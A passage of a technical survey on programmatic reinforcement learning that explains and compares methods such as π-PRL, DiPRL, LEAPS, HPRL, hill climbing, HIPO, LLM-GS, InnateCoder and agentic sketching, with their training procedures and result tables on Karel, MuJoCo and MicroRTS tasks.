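The second obstacle is the choice of structure. At each placeholder, the grammar allows either a controller, which completes the program, or another if-statement. π-PRL gives each option a trainable weight wᵢ, converts the weights into probabilities exp(wᵢ) / Σ exp(wⱼ), and uses them to average the options' outputs. With weights of 0.2 and 1.4, the probabilities are 0.23 and 0.77. If the first option returns 0.5 and the second −0.1, the mixture returns 0.04. This turns the whole tree of possible programs, up to a fixed depth, into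 one large differentiable policy.

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Hold the structure weights fixed and improve the numbers in conditions and controllers by policy gradient.
2. Hold the numbers fixed and improve the structure weights by policy gradient.
3. Repeat both steps until the reward stops rising.
4. Working down from the top of the tree, keep only the most probable option at each placeholder.
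5. Train the numbers in the remaining program further.

The number of operations needed to evaluate the full mixture can grow exponentially with depth, so Qiu and Zhu stop at six levels. Limits of five and seven gave similar results. On three of their four main tasks, finding the structure and retraining the result took fewer simulation steps than training the same final structure from scratch. Qiu and Zhu explain that the mixture is easier to train because it has many more adjustable numbers than the program it contains.

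One of their tasks puts a four-legged robot, the MuJoCo Ant, in a maze with three possible goals. The program that π-PRL found can be summarized as:

```
if B1 then 95% up + 5% left
else if B2 then 95% left + 5% right
else 13% down + 87% right
```

B1 and B2 are weighted sums of six numbers that describe the positions of the robot and the goal. Each of the four directions is a skill, which is a neural network already trained to walk that way. The program only controls how the skills are blended, so a reader can follow the robot's route but not how its legs move.

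Qiu and Zhu compared these programs with ones that imitate a neural teacher, which combined the same skills. Each figure is the final distance from the goal as a fraction of the starting distance, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Neural teacher | Program that copies it | π-PRL | π-PRL without skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Cross Maze | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Ant Random Goal | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
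| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Pusher | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

On the two Ant tasks, π-PRL's programs came about as close to the goal as the teacher, while the copies ended up roughly three times as far away. As with the longer route around the posts, good programs existed that imitation did not find. However, the results depended heavily on the skills. When the programs had to compute the robot's movements from weighted sums instead (last column), they barely got closer to the goal on the Ant tasks and covered only about 43% of the distance on HalfCheetah Hurdle and 64% on Pusher.

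### The loss from rounding

Turning a trained mixture into a single program can involve two kinds of rounding. The first, step 4 of π-PRL, rounds the structure. In the example above, keeping only the more probable option changes the output from 0.04 to −0.1. The second replaces each smooth if-statement with an ordinary one. Qiu and Zhu's final programs keep the smooth if-statements, which blend the outputs of several branches.

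Hu and colleagues applied both kinds of rounding in their experiments, and the results were much worse than Qiu and Zhu's. On the continuous tasks, they measured the final distance from the goal at each stage, and compared it with their own method, DiPRL. These are averages over three runs, without the scaling of the previous table:

| Task | π-PRL mixture | After rounding | After retraining | DiPRL program |
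|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Pusher2D | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ant RandomGoal | 1.84 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 2.79 | 6.29 | 4.43 | 1.76 |

Rounding increased the distance on every task, and retraining never brought it back to the mixture's level. The rewards followed a similar pattern. On Ant CrossMaze, the reward fell from 363 to −506 after rounding and recovered only to −224 after retraining. DiPRL's program got closer to the goal there than the mixture did but earned less reward, at 220.

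DiPRL tries to prevent the loss by making the structure nearly certain before rounding. Its grammar produces chains of if-statements, so the depth of a program determines its structure. With p_d as the probability of depth d, the uncertainty about the structure is the entropy

H = −Σ p_d log p_d.

The entropy H is log 6, or about 1.79, when six depths are equally likely, and 0 when one depth is certain. DiPRL adds a penalty of α(H − H̄) to the policy-gradient objective, where the target H̄ is one tenth of the maximum entropy, here 0.18. Training raises the weight α while H is above the target and lowers it otherwise.

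The entropy H limits how much probability rounding can discard. If m is the total probability of the discarded structures, then m ≤ 1 − e^(−H), so at the target entropy of 0.18, rounding discards at most about 16%. The return then changes by at most Δm/(1 − γ), where Δ is an upper bound on the difference in value between the kept and discarded structures. This bound is loose because a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies Δm by 100. DiPRL's entropy fell well below the target, to 2.4% of its maximum or less on every task. π-PRL's mixture still had 77% of its maximum entropy on DoorKey and 79% on Ant CrossMaze when rounding began.

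The penalty has to leave enough time for exploration. On DoorKey, where DiPRL scored 0.95, a target entropy of zero lowered the average score to 0.61, apparently because some runs settled on a poor structure too early. A target equal to the maximum entropy, which puts no pressure on the structure, gave 0.19. Fixed values of α were also unreliable. With α at 0.01, the mixture scored 0.62 on DoorKey, but the rounded program scored only 0.13. With α at 0.5, rounding barely lowered the DoorKey score, but the program did poorly on the lunar lander.

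Entropy doesn't explain all of the loss. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, π-PRL's mixture had already converged to one structure, with an entropy of 0.4% of the maximum, but rounding still reduced its reward from 250 to −849. Hu and colleagues attribute this to replacing the smooth tests with hard ones. DiPRL's penalty acts only on the structure, so its bound doesn't cover this rounding of the tests. DiPRL's program did well on the task anyway. The hard tests may also partly explain why Qiu and Zhu could recover the mixture's performance by retraining and Hu and colleagues could not.

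### What each method needs and how it fails

| | Teacher | Language | Simulator | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROPEL | Current program plus a network, renewed every round | Any language that imitation can fit, with numerical actions | An ordinary one | A bad starting policy, from which policy gradients find no reliable improvement |
| State machines | One plan per starting position | A few modes with simple conditions | A model of the dynamics, without randomness | Too many modes or transitions |
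| π-PRL and DiPRL | None | Differentiable operations and a limited depth | An ordinary one | Rounding loses reward, or the structure settles too early |

PROPEL suits problems for which an engineer can already write a safe but slow controller. The state-machine method suits tasks that repeat a short cycle and for which someone can supply a good model of the physics. Inala and colleagues suggest learning the model from data if nobody has one, but their experiments didn't test this. π-PRL and DiPRL need neither a handwritten controller nor a physics model, but every operation in the language must have a smooth version.

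A fixed teacher is still useful when the student can copy it well. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, VIPER with a PPO teacher scored −68 on Acrobot and −97 on MountainCar, better than DiPRL's −80 and −111. DiPRL did better on DoorKey, where VIPER scored 0.55 although its teacher scored 0.97, and on the lunar lander, where DiPRL scored 260 and VIPER 164. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, PPO failed, so VIPER had no good policy to copy.

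DiPRL's language contains only if-statements. Hu and colleagues warn that if a task needs a loop, the method may produce a readable but suboptimal program.

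## Searching for programs with loops from reward alone

π-PRL and DiPRL can train programs by gradient because an if-statement has a smooth version. Languages with loops are often too discontinuous for that, as Carvalho and colleagues note. In Karel, changing one word in a loop's condition can turn a two-step walk into one that never ends.

Two competing approaches search for programs with loops using reward alone, without a teacher. LEAPS (Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis) trains a neural network to turn vectors into programs, then searches among the vectors. Hill climbing searches by editing the programs directly.

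### LEAPS, stage one: turning programs into vectors

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained to compress something and then restore it. In LEAPS, the encoder reads a Karel program one token at a time and outputs a vector of 256 numbers. The decoder writes a program from that vector, also one token at a time, and a syntax checker blocks any token the grammar doesn't allow at that point. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs and trained the networks on 35,000 of them, keeping the rest for validation and testing. The programs aren't tied to any particular task, so the same space of vectors can be used for every task.

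The first of three losses asks the decoder to rebuild the text:

L = −E[log p(ρ | z)] + β · KL(q(z | ρ) ‖ p(z)).

Here ρ is the program and z its vector. The first term is small when the decoder gives the original tokens a high probability. The encoder outputs a distribution q, from which LEAPS draws z, and the second term keeps q close to a standard normal distribution p. As a result, the decoder learns to decode slightly different vectors into the same program, and a randomly drawn vector usually decodes to a sensible program. The weight β was 0.1.

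A program's text is a poor guide to its behavior, so a space that groups programs by text would put programs that behave differently next to each other. `REPEAT R=2 r( move r)` and `move move` make the robot do exactly the same thing, but the only token they share is `move`. `WHILE c( frontIsClear c) w( move w)` and `WHILE c( noMarkersPresent c) w( move w)` differ in one token, but the robot stops at a wall in the first and at a marker in the second.

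The second loss therefore compares behavior. LEAPS runs the original program and the rebuilt one from the same starting states and measures the fraction of the run before their actions first differ. If one program's actions are move, move, turnLeft, move and the other's are move, move, turnRight, move, the match is 2/4 = 0.5, even though three of the four actions agree. Running a program has no gradient, so LEAPS trains on this measure with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, treating each token as an action.

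For the third loss, another network receives the vector and the current state and predicts each action the program takes. This network is differentiable, so its gradient passes back into the encoder and trains it to store information about the program's behavior in the vector. After training, the network predicted 96.5% of actions and 91.3% of whole sequences correctly. LEAPS doesn't use this network to solve tasks.

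Trivedi and colleagues also checked whether programs with similar vectors behave alike. On the test programs, the average match was 0.22 with the text loss alone and 0.28 with action prediction added. Adding the loss that runs the rebuilt programs did not change this figure. Even the best of these spaces is fairly rough, since neighboring programs diverge after about a quarter of the run.

### Stage two: the cross-entropy method

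LEAPS searches the space with the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradient. With the settings for Harvester, one round goes like this:

1. Take the current centre, a vector of 256 numbers. In the first round this is a random vector.
2. Make 32 copies of it and add random noise to every number, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
3. Decode the 32 vectors into programs, run each program from ten random starting states and average its return.
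4. Keep the best tenth, here three programs, and average their vectors, giving more weight to those with higher returns. This average is the next centre.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the two best vectors were (1.0, 0.2), with a return of 0.6, and (0.6, 0.6), with a return of 0.2. If the weights are proportional to the returns, the new centre is (0.9, 0.3). The search runs for up to 1,000 rounds and stops early if it solves the task in ten rounds in a row. On Harvester, the noise shrinks to 0.1 over the first 500 rounds, so the search starts wide and then narrows.

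Averaging only helps if the space between good vectors also contains good programs, and that is what the two behavior losses are for. To test them, Trivedi and colleagues asked each version of the method to reproduce the behavior of four programs from the test set. The score is the match described above plus 0.1 for a valid program, so the maximum is 1.1:

| Method | One WHILE loop | One WHILE, two IFs, one IFELSE | Average of all four |
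|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation, no vectors | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Text loss only | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Text and rebuilt behavior | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Text and predicted actions | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| All three losses | 1.06 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| All three, but best of 64 random vectors | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

In direct generation, a network learns from reward to write the program token by token. The network mostly wrote long strings of actions and rarely a loop. Trivedi and colleagues think this is because an action brings reward immediately, so the network settles on actions before it has tried much else. Without the cross-entropy method, the learned space does about as well as direct generation (last row), which suggests that the space is not enough by itself. The scores for the hardest program vary a lot between the five runs, so the order of the middle rows is less certain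 than the gap between the top row and the full method.

### Scores on six Karel tasks

The next table compares LEAPS with VIPER and two neural agents. One neural agent observes the whole grid, while the other gets only the perceptions a Karel program can use. All figures are average returns over five runs.

| Task | What the robot has to do | LEAPS | Network, whole grid | Network, Karel's perceptions | VIPER |
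|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | Climb to a marker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| FourCorner | Put a marker in each corner | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| TopOff | Add a marker wherever the bottom row has one | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Maze | Find a marker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| CleanHouse | Collect ten markers in a house of several rooms | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Harvester | Collect a marker from every square | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

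(In one passage, Trivedi and colleagues describe FourCorner as collecting markers, but their reward function pays for placing them.)

LEAPS has or ties for the best score on every task except Harvester, though its 0.18 on CleanHouse is still a failure. It also learned from a different amount of experience than the networks. The networks trained for 2 million steps, whereas a single LEAPS search with 32 vectors can run 320,000 episodes of many steps each.

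For another baseline, Trivedi and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the action sequences that the random programs had produced, rather than on the programs, and let a network choose among the resulting vectors. This baseline scored at most 0.19 on every task except Maze. The result suggests that a recorded series of moves is much less reusable than the loop that produced it, although the comparison isn't exact because its vectors had 10 dimensions instead of 256.

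### HPRL: composing several programs

*Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) attributes LEAPS's weaker scores to two limitations. LEAPS can only find programs similar to those it was trained on, and each candidate program gets a single return for the whole episode, which doesn't show which part of the program was good.

They first improved the training set by generating a million programs, leaving out those that return the robot to where it started, repeat themselves, or contain actions that cancel out, such as `turnLeft` followed by `turnRight`. With these programs, LEAPS's score rose from 0.45 to 0.82 on Harvester, but only from 0.18 to 0.28 on CleanHouse. The Harvester result supports Trivedi and colleagues' explanation that the random programs were too simple for that task. However, the new set is also 20 times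 larger, so the filtering may not account for all of the improvement.

Their main change, HPRL, lets a neural network called the meta-policy put several programs together:

1. The meta-policy looks at the grid and outputs a vector.
2. The decoder turns the vector into a program, which runs until it ends or the robot has taken 100 actions.
3. The meta-policy receives the reward and sees the new state of the grid, then outputs the next vector.
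4. After five programs the episode ends. The composed policy is the five programs in sequence.

PPO trains the meta-policy, which receives a reward after each program, so a bad third program doesn't count against a good first one. When Liu and colleagues withheld all reward until the fifth program finished, learning was slower on both tasks they tried. They also compressed the vectors to 64 numbers, since a meta-policy with many outputs is hard to train. With 16 numbers, the CleanHouse score fell to 0.47, while 128 and 256 were no better than 64. They dropped the loss that required running rebuilt programs because it was slow and unstable and gave no significant gain.

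HPRL scored 1.00 on all six Karel tasks, but two of them, StairClimber and Maze, turned out to be very easy. The best of 1,000 programs drawn at random from the learned space also scored 1.00 on each.

Composition takes HPRL beyond the training programs, but not very far. Liu and colleagues asked both methods to reproduce long strings of actions. At 25 tokens, LEAPS scored 0.59 and HPRL 0.60. At 100 tokens, well beyond the 40-token limit in training, LEAPS scored 0.13 and HPRL 0.26. The printed programs also leave out part of the composed policy, because the rule for choosing them is in a neural network, the meta-policy. It takes the grid as input before choosing each program, so it can choose different ones for a different starting state. The five printed programs may therefore describe only one episode.

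### Hill climbing on the programs themselves

Carvalho and colleagues tested whether all this was necessary. Their method has no learned space and works directly on the syntax tree:

1. Write a random program, using the same probabilities for the grammar's rules as LEAPS did for its training programs.
2. Make 250 mutated copies.
3. Run each copy from 16 starting states and average its return.
4. If the best copy beats the current program, move to it and go back to step 2. Otherwise start again from a new random program.

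To mutate a program, the method picks a node in the syntax tree at random, deletes one of the parts below it, and grows a replacement by applying the grammar's rules at random. It rejects the result if it exceeds the size limits. For example, in the program from the section on languages, if the robot is standing on a marker, it picks the marker up and moves on. A mutation might replace the condition with `frontIsClear`, replace `move` with a loop that runs to the next wall, or replace the whole if-statement with unrelated code. The rest of the program is unchanged. The search ends after a million program evaluations.

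Hill climbing scored 1.00 on all six Karel tasks. Carvalho and colleagues then used the four tasks of Karel-Hard, which Liu and colleagues had designed to be more difficult. In DoorKey (a different puzzle from the one in DiPRL's experiments), the robot picks up a marker to open a door and then has to reach another marker behind it. In OneStroke, it has to visit every square without crossing its own path. In Seeder, it has to put exactly one marker on every square, and in Snake, it collects markers while avoiding a body that grows with each one.

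| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Beam search over vectors | Hill climbing over programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The LEAPS and HPRL scores come from earlier papers, so the runs were not done under identical conditions. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) points out that HPRL's evaluation differs slightly because it discounts the rewards of later programs, and reruns HPRL with a budget of a million programs. The last two columns each average 32 runs, and the gaps on DoorKey and Snake are far larger than their standard errors.

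The beam search is a useful control because it searches the same kind of space as LEAPS, but keeps the 16 best vectors and copies each one instead of averaging them into a single centre. It also scored 1.00 on all six of the original tasks. So LEAPS's scores of 0.45 on Harvester and 0.18 on CleanHouse don't prove that the learned space lacks good programs. Averaging was probably part of the problem, since the midpoint between two good vectors can decode to a bad program.

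For Seeder, the beam search found a short program with one loop inside another. The robot puts down a marker and moves two squares. If it lands on a marker, it keeps turning right and moving until it finds an empty square. Then it starts again. The program earned the full score, though it's far from obvious that these steps fill the whole grid.

### Why the learned space did not help

On DoorKey, every search over vectors stopped at 0.50, the reward for picking up the first marker. From there, most small changes don't increase the reward, and many lose what the program has already achieved. Hill climbing can escape such a local maximum only by starting again, which makes it a good way to compare the two spaces.

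Carvalho and colleagues ran it in both spaces from 10,000 random starting points per task. They measured the convergence rate for a target return g, which is the share of these climbs that reach g or better before getting stuck. Direct search's rate was never lower and often much higher, including on tasks where the final scores were equal.

Even in the better space, few climbs get past 0.5 on DoorKey or Snake. Restarting makes up for this. If one climb in a hundred succeeds, a hundred climbs have a 63% chance of at least one success. Restarts are also quick with direct search, because mutating a program takes 0.002 seconds, while producing a neighbor in the vector space takes 0.029 seconds.

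The two spaces were about equally smooth in behavior, even though LEAPS's extra losses were meant to provide that smoothness. Carvalho and colleagues mutated programs up to ten times in a row and measured how long their actions continued to match the original's. The syntax tree, without any training, did about as well as the vectors. The vectors did better with very little noise, but partly because many of the "new" vectors decoded to the same program as before, which doesn't help a search. Starting points don't explain the difference in search results either, since the results hardly changed when the researchers started each search from the other space's random programs.

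The learned space contains good DoorKey programs. Carvalho and colleagues encoded a program with a return of 0.94 as a vector and then decoded it. The decoded program lacked the original's second WHILE loop and scored −0.5. But a search from that vector, with 1,000 neighbors per step, reached a program that scored 0.72, which no search from the 10,000 random starts had found.

This example suggests a reason for the difference, though Carvalho and colleagues don't claim to have proved one. A mutation keeps everything outside the replaced part, so a program that already opens the door can keep that part while the search changes the rest. The decoder rewrites the whole program from a slightly different vector and can damage the part that already worked. Carvalho and colleagues themselves argue that a learned space should either contain far fewer programs or lead the search more reliably towards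 good ones, and that these spaces fail to do at least one of the two.

A learned space also depends on the conditions of its training. In a stricter version of Karel, where an invalid action ends the episode, the vector searches fell even further behind, presumably because the autoencoder had learned from runs in which such actions didn't end the episode. All of these experiments use Karel and programs of at most 45 tokens, so a learned space might still help with longer programs or in other languages.

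### Organizing the search by behavior without vectors

A random edit often changes a program's text without changing what it does, for example inside a branch that never runs. Evaluating the edited program is then a waste of computation. In *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024), Moraes and Lelis try to avoid this. While searching for a policy on a first task, their method builds a library of programs that behave differently from one another. On later tasks, it uses this library to define which programs are neighbors, so a step in the search is more likely to change the policy's behavior.

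They tested the idea in MicroRTS, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. Hill climbing needed fewer samples with these neighbors than with ordinary edits to the syntax tree, and the resulting policies compared favorably with the winners of the last three MicroRTS competitions. Like LEAPS, this method aims to put programs with similar behavior close together, but it searches over the programs directly and trains no decoder. However, it needs an earlier task to learn the library from, and the evidence comes from a single game.

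### Programs as reusable skills

Some of the researchers behind HPRL later searched the learned space for a set of skills rather than one complete policy. Lin, Lee and colleagues present this method, HIPO, in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*. In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill that runs for several steps before another takes over. HIPO finds three or five programs to use as options, then trains a neural network to choose among them. After each program ends, the network receives the grid and the last option used as input, and picks the next option or ends the episode. An earlier paper by Lin and colleagues, *Program Machine Policy*, describes a very similar design, presented as a state machine whose modes are programs.

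HIPO searches for the programs one at a time with the cross-entropy method, but it changes the score in two ways. To make the programs different, it multiplies a candidate's return by σ(−c), where c is the highest cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and those of the programs already chosen. A candidate keeps 27% of its return if its vector points in the same direction as an earlier one (c = 1), and 50% if it is unrelated to them (c = 0). To make sure the programs work together, HIPO runs the candidate in random sequences with the earlier programs and scores the sequences instead of the candidate alone.

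Lin and colleagues compared HIPO with hill climbing on Karel-Long, a new set of tasks that take more than 3,000 steps. In Farmer, for example, the robot fills a field with markers and then collects them, ten times over. In Inf-Harvester, new markers keep appearing and the robot has to collect nearly 400.

| Task | HIPO | Hill climbing | LEAPS | HPRL | Network, whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
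| Seesaw | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Up-N-Down | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Farmer | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Inf-DoorKey | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Inf-Harvester | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

HIPO is well ahead on four of the five tasks. The network that chooses the options is essential, because picking them at random scored at most 0.02 on those four. The search for varied and compatible programs matters too. When HIPO instead used programs from several runs of the plain cross-entropy method as options, it scored 0.03 on Farmer and 0.11 on Inf-DoorKey.

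This is good evidence for combining several programs, but it doesn't settle whether to search over vectors or over programs. Hill climbing had to produce one fixed program whose only input is the robot's immediate surroundings, while HIPO has a network that takes the whole grid as input. A fairer test, which Lin and colleagues didn't run, would use hill climbing to find the options and train the same network on top. They don't list hill climbing results for Karel-Hard, where HIPO scored 1.00 on DoorKey, 0.62 on OneStroke, 0.97 on Seeder and 0.36 on Snake. Hill climbing's published scores are better on all of these except DoorKey. An ordinary network given the whole grid also did well on Karel-Hard, scoring 0.96 on Seeder and 0.67 on Snake.

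HIPO also gives up some readability. In HPRL and HIPO a neural network directs the programs, although *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, classes LEAPS and its successors with methods in which a program directs lower-level agents. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that HIPO is only partly interpretable, since a person can read each option but not the reason for choosing it. They try to compensate by extracting a state machine from the network. The state machine for Farmer has five programs as its modes and switches between them according to 31 different codes, which another neural network computes from the grid.

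## Using language models to propose programs

Hill climbing starts from random programs, so it does not use what people know about the task, for instance that a robot facing a locked door should look for the key first. A language model can turn an English description of the task into a program that already has the steps in the right order. The program usually contains mistakes, but a search can score it by its return and improve it.

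### LLM-GS: Python first, then the DSL

*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* introduces LLM-GS, which works like this on the Karel tasks:

1. The user describes the map, the robot's starting position, the goal and the reward in a few sentences. A fixed prompt adds the actions and perceptions that Karel programs can use.
2. GPT-4 writes a short Python program for the task and then its own translation into Karel's language.
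3. A converter also translates the Python by fixed rules, for example from `while b: s` to `WHILE c( b c) w( s w)`. The model's own translation is a backup.
4. LLM-GS runs the resulting programs and sorts them by return. If none is perfect, hill climbing starts from the best one, and moves on to the next when it gets stuck.

For DoorKey, the model wrote this:

```
def run():
    while not markersPresent():
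        if frontIsClear():
            move()
        else:
            turnLeft()
    pickMarker()
    turnLeft()
    (the same while loop again)
    putMarker()
```

The two stages are right, but the navigation is poor. Once the robot reaches a wall, it circles the room along the edge, so it can miss a key in the middle. It also turns only when something blocks it, so it can walk past an open door on its right. In a similar example, hill climbing kept the two stages and repaired the navigation in both.

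The detour through Python helps because models have seen a great deal of Python and very little Karel. Karel's lettered brackets have to match, and a conditional with an `ELSE` must begin with `IFELSE` instead of `IF`. GPT-4 often got such details wrong, or wrote a loop on `True`, which the language doesn't have. A small script repairs the common errors. Averaged over the ten Karel tasks, the results were:

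| What the model writes | Programs that run | Return of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| Karel's language only | 73% | 0.70 |
| Python only | 80% | 0.76 |
| Both | 90% | 0.77 |

Having the model write each program in both Python and Karel's language mainly avoids wasted programs, since the best program is hardly better than with Python alone. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Snake, only 30% of the programs written directly in Karel's language would run, compared with 99% when the model wrote both. On Seeder, writing directly in Karel's language produced the most valid programs. Valid code can still be a bad policy. For example, the best Snake program scored 0.09 whichever way the model wrote it.

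The search that follows, scheduled hill climbing, changes the number of neighbors k that it tries at each step:

log₂ k = 5(1 − r) + 11r,

where r rises from 0 to 1 as the search uses up its budget of a million programs. So k grows from 32 to 2,048, passing 256 after 1,000 programs and about 1,550 after 100,000. If the model's program is nearly right, a few neighbors are enough to fix it, and a search that is still running after 100,000 programs probably needs a wider look around. With k fixed, 32 worked best on CleanHouse and 2,048 on DoorKey, while the schedule did well on both. Its exact shape made no significant difference.

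On DoorKey, LLM-GS converged after about 500,000 programs, while LEAPS, HPRL, the beam search over vectors and ordinary hill climbing had not converged after a million. By the end of the search, LLM-GS was significantly better than hill climbing on all of the ten tasks except Harvester and CleanHouse. On StairClimber, FourCorners and TopOff, the model's first batch contained a perfect program. The method still needs many episodes on hard tasks. It runs each program from 32 starting states, so 500,000 programs take 16 million episodes.

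The researchers also had GPT-4 revise its own DoorKey programs without the search. In one example, they gave it a record of the robot's route and the lines of code that had run. GPT-4 added a test for an opening on the right, and the program's return rose from 0.5 to 0.81. On average, though, the gains stopped after two rounds. The model dates from April 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### InnateCoder: thousands of small pieces

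In *InnateCoder*, Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025) break the model's programs into pieces and use the pieces as edits, whereas LLM-GS uses whole programs as starting points. They ask a model for 100 programs for a Karel task, or 120 for the strategy game MicroRTS. From each program, they extract the part under every syntax-tree node that came from a placeholder. For example, `if b1 then c1 c2` yields the whole program, `b1`, `c1`, `c2` and `c1 c2`.

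Many pieces do the same thing, so InnateCoder runs some of them to collect between 300 and 700 game states and records which action each piece would take in each state. Where several pieces give identical lists of actions, it keeps one. It also drops bare conditions such as `b1`, which take no action. Hill climbing then makes 60% of its edits by replacing part of the program with a piece of the same grammatical type. The other 40% are ordinary random edits, so the search can still reach any program in the language. Moraes and Lelis tried the same idea of searching among behaviors in 2024, but their pieces came from an earlier task instead of a language model.

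The next table gives average returns on Karel after 100,000 episodes, in the stricter version where bumping into a wall ends the episode. The table omits four tasks on which all three methods scored 1.00.

| Task | HPRL | Hill climbing | InnateCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvester | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| OneStroke | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
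| Seeder | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Snake | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

InnateCoder is ahead on every row, though on DoorKey it still gets no further than the key.

The best complete program from the model did poorly on every task, so the pieces were worth more than the programs they came from. One weak MicroRTS program, for instance, contained two useful lines that give priority to training up to five workers, and strong policies often contain similar lines. (GPT-4's complete Karel programs did much better in LLM-GS, perhaps because it could write Python and hitting a wall was less costly.)

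The source of the pieces matters, because pieces cut from random programs made the MicroRTS search worse than ordinary hill climbing. The number of pieces also matters. On one small map, sets of 1,400 or fewer did worse than sets of 5,000, 7,000 and 30,000, which worked equally well. Moraes and colleagues print a 14-line policy in which eight lines come from four pieces. All four were in a set of 5,000, but none was in a set of 1,400 from another run. Using a larger model seems to matter less, because GPT-3.5 supplied pieces about as good as GPT-4o's.

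Nine of the resulting policies also played against the winners of the last three MicroRTS competitions, two of which were written by people and one of which is a neural network. Policies with pieces from both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 won 63% of matches, counting a draw as half a win. Against Mayari, one of the handwritten winners, they won only 46%, while policies with pieces from GPT-4o alone won 71%. The policies had trained against opponents written in the same DSL, but none of the competition winners is written in it.

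### Leaving the numbers to an optimizer

Karel programs contain hardly any numbers, but a walking robot's controller depends on them. A language model may write a formula of the right form and guess its constants badly, in which case a good structure gets a low score and the search discards it. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, therefore tune the constants before they judge the program:

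1. Show the model two of the best programs so far and ask for a better one, in Python.
2. Replace every number in the new program with a parameter. There are usually fewer than 20.
3. Tune the parameters for 100 rounds with an evolution strategy, which changes them at random and keeps the change if the simulated robot earns more reward.
4. Store the program with its tuned score, treating programs that differ only in their numbers as one, and go back to step 1.

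The method divides the work much as NDPS does, but a language model chooses the program's structure, without a sketch. It used a small model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, running on two consumer graphics cards. The tuning ran on the CPU at the same time, so it didn't make the runs longer. Both versions in the table had the same number of hours to run. The reward is at most 1 per step for 1,000 steps.

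| Task | Model chooses the numbers | Optimizer tunes them |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah, running | 159.1 | 252 |
| Quadruped, walking | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Unitree A1 robot, walking backward | 33.8 | 152.5 |

Tuning helps most on the two four-legged robots, which have 12 joints to control. Full reward on the last three tasks requires a speed of 10 meters per second, and the cheetah reaches 2.5. Bosio and colleagues report that with tuning, the search reaches a given score in less than a tenth of the steps. But each step is one generated program, which now needs a hundred rounds of simulation.

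The printed policies are all under 35 lines, but they are less clear than they look. The ball-in-cup program acts only if an absolute value is greater than −12.071, a condition that is always true. In the cheetah program, the model named the fourth to sixth inputs `vel`, although the first eight inputs are positions. A reader who trusted the name would think that the robot reacts to its speed.

### A coding agent with a search tool

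A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, so it can test a program and rewrite it. Gumin and colleagues compared such an agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, with plain symbolic search on their 14 continuous games. The search builds every expression the language allows, from the smallest up, skips the banned patterns and tests each complete policy. A policy's score is its worst result over 5 to 50 random levels, so one failure is enough to reject it. Most bad policies fail on their first level, and judging a policy took only 1.07 runs on average.

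They also combined the two in a method called agentic sketching. The agent writes a program with a hole in it, such as

```
(if empty (if amAttacker (goto target) HOLE) use)
```

and asks the search to fill the hole with every expression up to a chosen size. It can also ban further patterns. In this example it would rule out testing `empty` or `amAttacker` again, because the program has already settled both by the time it reaches the hole. The search returns the best fillings with their scores, and the agent keeps or changes the sketch.

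Each method had 20 minutes per game. The scores below are relative to the search, averaged over all 14 games.

| Method | Score | Policies tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Symbolic search alone | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | 171,000 |

On its own, the agent beat the search on only one game, Pathfinding, where it scored 6 to the search's 5. In ButtonCheese, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear and then collects it. The agent never tried the strategy that the search found, which was to circle the button until the map was full of cheese and only then start collecting.

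Agentic sketching beat the search on 12 games, tied on Seek and lost on Dodgeball, 9 to 12. It spent 91% of its time waiting for the language model, so it tested few policies. But it could reach much larger programs, with sketches of up to 111 elements, while the search never got past 30. The extra bans helped on eight games and made no difference on the others.

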